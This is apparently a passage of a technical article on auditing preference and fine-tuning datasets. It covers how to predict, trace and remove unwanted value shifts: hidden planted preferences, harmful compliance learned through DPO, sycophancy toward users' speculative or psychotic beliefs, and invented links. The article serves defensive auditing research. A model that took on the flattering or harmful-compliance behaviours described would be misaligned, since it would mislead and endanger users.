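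They also trained Olmo on 16,000 of its preference pairs and, separately, on the same pairs with the labels reversed. Reversing a label only changes the sign of u, so the method predicts equal and opposite changes. But the reversed labels had larger effects, mostly because refusals rose, and the effects of the original labels were harder to predict. The researchers conclude that making this model safer is easier than undoing the safety it has already learned.

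Comparing the chosen and rejected replies can even predict a change in the wrong direction. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, chosen replies tend to be safer than rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make Olmo safer. Olmo instead became less safe, because the chosen replies were still much less safe than its own. An auditor should therefore also compare the chosen replies with the model's usual replies.

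Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a similar tool. To build one, a developer collects replies that show a trait and replies that oppose it, then takes the difference in average activity at each layer. The developer keeps the vector that steers the model most strongly towards the trait. Chen and colleagues compared the effects of several datasets along a single vector. This avoids comparing different values, but the developer must train the same model on known datasets before predicting the effect of a new one.

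Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether such vectors reveal side effects. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and measured the effect on 66 values. The best methods based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with these effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. No measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89. An auditor therefore can't rely on a dataset's stated purpose to predict which other values it will change.

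In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how often a specific behaviour will occur. They run the starting model on the dataset and combine its activity at the last token of each example to get an average, h. While the model answers a test question, they add αh to its activity, where α sets the strength. They tested this on datasets with hidden preferences, like those in subliminal learning. Keyword filters and GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in the text. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

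| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over values of α from 0 to 8, and an auditor who doesn't know the outcome has no obvious way to pick the same α.

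The method ranked the datasets badly on safety. It predicted more unsafe answers after training on either of two harmless instruction datasets (47.3% and 52.1%) than on either of two coding datasets (45.1% and 44.9%). In fact, models trained on the coding datasets gave more unsafe answers (47.9% and 45.4%) than those trained on the instruction datasets (41.9% and 44.9%). The method uses about a fifth of the GPU time of fine-tuning, but the auditor must already know which behaviour to test for.

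### Finding out what the labels reward

An auditor with no particular suspicion can look for whatever most consistently separates chosen replies from rejected ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a long list of numbers as a few active features. They train it on the difference between the text embeddings of the two replies in each pair. It has 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model then reads pairs with a high value of a feature and describes what they have in common, and the researchers keep only descriptions that match the feature on new pairs. Finally, they estimate the feature's effect on the label:

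P(A over B) = σ(c + βz + γℓ),

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and c is a constant. Including ℓ keeps a preference for long replies from looking like a preference for something else.

Even without labels, the features show which preferences a dataset can measure, so a developer can check whether enough pairs differ in honesty before paying annotators.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and found that some favour opposite behaviours. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on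 the altered data. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss elsewhere. They did not train an assistant with this reward model, so the effect on its behaviour is unknown.

The descriptions can also be misleading. In a third dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that most of the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. The annotators seem to have disliked irrelevant advice, but a reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even when they are relevant.

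Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use features from inside the language model and check their predictions by training it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the dataset that Olmo 3's developers used for post-training. For a group of pairs k and a group of related features m, they compute

Δ = (average of chosen minus rejected, inside k) − (the same average, outside k),

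where the averages measure how much more the features in m appear in the chosen reply. Subtracting the second average removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as longer chosen replies.

The team then ran DPO and compared the model's replies before and after. Predictions that started from a feature and searched the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

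Bhalla and colleagues found many pairs in Dolci whose chosen reply complied with an unsafe request. As they predicted, DPO made the model comply with more harmful requests, which is consistent with the fall in Olmo 3's safety-related values. They also found narrower patterns, such as replies that flattered users who had speculative theories of physics or included links on sensitive topics. After training, the model invented almost all of its links.

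Removing these patterns was harder than finding them. The most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests was reward shaping, which replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s is a score for the unwanted concept. Raising λ could make refusals stronger than training on the data alone would have. But of the four narrow patterns the team tried to suppress, only invented links became less frequent by a statistically significant amount. Deleting examples of questionable fan fiction from the DPO data did not stop the model from learning to write more of it. The SFT data contained a larger cluster of similar stories, so DPO may have amplified something the model had already learned.

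### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Researchers usually test attribution methods on datasets they have poisoned themselves, because nobody knows the true causes of behaviour in a real dataset (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025). In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) instead studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)".

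The researchers collected 150 prompts that triggered this change. For each prompt, they ran the SFT model on both the harmful answer and the refusal, and took the difference in its internal activity. They averaged these differences to make a probe. They computed the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected replies in each of OLMo 2's 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

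| Change to the preference data before retraining | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Reverse the labels on the top 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Delete all pairs with a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

Twenty language models had written the replies. If they had contributed equally, dropping four of them would remove about 37% of the pairs, while dropping the 30,000 top-ranked pairs removes 8%. The 84% is therefore not evidence that choosing by source is more precise. Each ranking method also gave a different set of four models.

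Deleting pairs and reversing them both slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, and reversing them also slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Reversing reduced the harmful behaviour more than deleting did, probably because each reversed pair taught the model to refuse. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred replies when OLMo's developers built the dataset, so many of these labels may have been errors.

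Scoring the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. The probe outperformed both at 30,000 deletions, but both outperformed the probe at the smallest number of deletions tested. Xiao and Aranguri also compared the results with random deletion. The harmful behaviour could be traced to visible examples in the training data, unlike Olmo 3's sycophancy, on which the same method failed.

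The lowest-ranked pairs in OLMo 2's data trained the model in the opposite direction, because their chosen replies refused and their rejected replies complied. The MATS researchers found the same pattern in Olmo 3 when they traced its tendency, after DPO, to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The highest-scoring pair favoured compliance, and the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusal. Such a ranking identifies examples on both sides but does not show why one side prevailed.

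Other unwanted behaviours come from an accidental link between a type of prompt and a type of reply. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5 said that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They found such cases with SURF, an automated search that needs access only to a model's replies. In each round, a language model writes roughly 360 prompts from random combinations of attributes, such as formal vocabulary or a medical topic. A judge scores the replies for the unwanted behaviour, and the next round favours attributes from the prompts whose replies scored highest.

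The tracing tool TURF requires access to the training data. A language model lists ten attributes of each training prompt and ten of each reply. To trace a bad reply, TURF finds the 1,000 reply attributes most similar to the fault and counts the prompt attributes that occur in the same examples. Tülu 3, for example, sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. In 831 of the 1,000 matches, the prompt attributes included formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

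A few hundred examples can be enough to make a model link a type of question to one response, even where that response is wrong. Tülu 3 learned from only 220 of its 940,000 SFT prompts that the Allen Institute for AI had made it, but it sometimes said the institute had made other companies' models too. About 250 other prompts corrected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

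Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause of these denials by retraining. Removing the corrections or adding examples that confirmed true inventions reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Adding examples has the advantage of teaching the model to tell true claims from false ones. The study traced behaviour only to SFT data and tested only single replies, so it does not show how such links develop in long conversations or during reinforcement learning.

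### A procedure for the auditor

An auditor can combine these methods by first running checks that take little compute on the whole dataset, then using training runs only to test the few suspicions that remain.

| Step | Action | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Project a random 1% of the data onto vectors for many values | Forward passes on the sample, without training | Missing small groups of examples, or mistaking more refusals for many separate changes |
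| Rank | Score every example for the values that the prediction flags | About $30 for 378,000 pairs with a probe, or $500 with a language-model judge | Using a vector that mixes several traits |
| Cluster | Group examples by prompt, source and what the labels reward | A feature model, or a language model to label every example | Trusting a misleading description |
| Read | Read examples from the top, from each suspicious cluster, and at random | 10 hours for 300 pairs, at two minutes each | Missing evidence that people can't see |
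| Retrain | Change the suspect examples, and separately an equal number of random ones | Several training runs | Leaving other examples that teach the same thing |

The auditor needs something to compare the prediction with. They can run the same calculation on an older dataset whose effects the developer has already measured, and look for values that rank much higher or lower in the new dataset.

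Clustering makes up for the prediction's main weakness, because a group of 250 examples can stand out as a cluster even if it barely affects the average. The auditor should therefore cluster the full dataset, not just the 1% sample. Labeling each reply with its source also helps, because one vendor or teacher model may account for most of a suspicious cluster.

The 300 pairs to read could be 100 from the top of the ranking, 100 from suspicious clusters and 100 chosen at random. The random pairs can be used to estimate how common a problem is, which the top-ranked pairs can't. Hiding the ranks and labels from the reader also helps, because someone who knows that a pair scored highly for flattery is more likely to see flattery in it.

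Retraining is the only step that tests causes directly. It should start with a small model or a sample of the data, and it needs several runs for each version of the training set. If the rate of a behaviour varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance. With four runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 2.1 points.

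If deleting the suspect examples doesn't change the behaviour, the auditor should try reversing their labels or replacing the replies before concluding that they are harmless. The Olmo 3 filtering study showed how easily other data can sustain a behaviour. The auditor should also test each retrained model's general ability and whether it refuses harmless requests, in case the change has caused a new problem.

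### What a clean audit establishes

Suppose an auditor reads 300 random examples and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of the dataset were visibly bad, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. But a dataset of 378,000 pairs could still contain almost 3,800 bad ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 or so invention examples in Tülu 3's data, an auditor would have to read about 11,000 random examples. Even then, the auditor would have little reason for concern, because a single such example would look like a correct response to a false claim.

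A clean audit result is more reassuring if the audit catches most real problems. Suppose again that 20% of datasets shift values in an unwanted way, and that the audit raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. A clean result lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to 5% if the audit catches 80% of the bad datasets, but only to 18% if it catches 20% of them.

The effect of a preference pair depends on the model, so a clean audit also applies only to a particular starting model and training method. It covers only the values and situations the auditor tested, and later training may weaken or amplify the dataset's effects.

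An auditor can estimate the detection rate by asking a colleague to plant unwanted behaviours in copies of the dataset, then counting how many the audit finds. The planted behaviours have to resemble realistic ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that regenerating the training data for one planted behaviour by a different process made the behaviour consistently harder to detect with interpretability tools. It also changed the ranking of training methods by how detectable they made the behaviour. The colleague should therefore plant behaviours in several ways, including a few hundred examples in one narrow format and a faint preference spread across the whole dataset, and report the detection rate for each.
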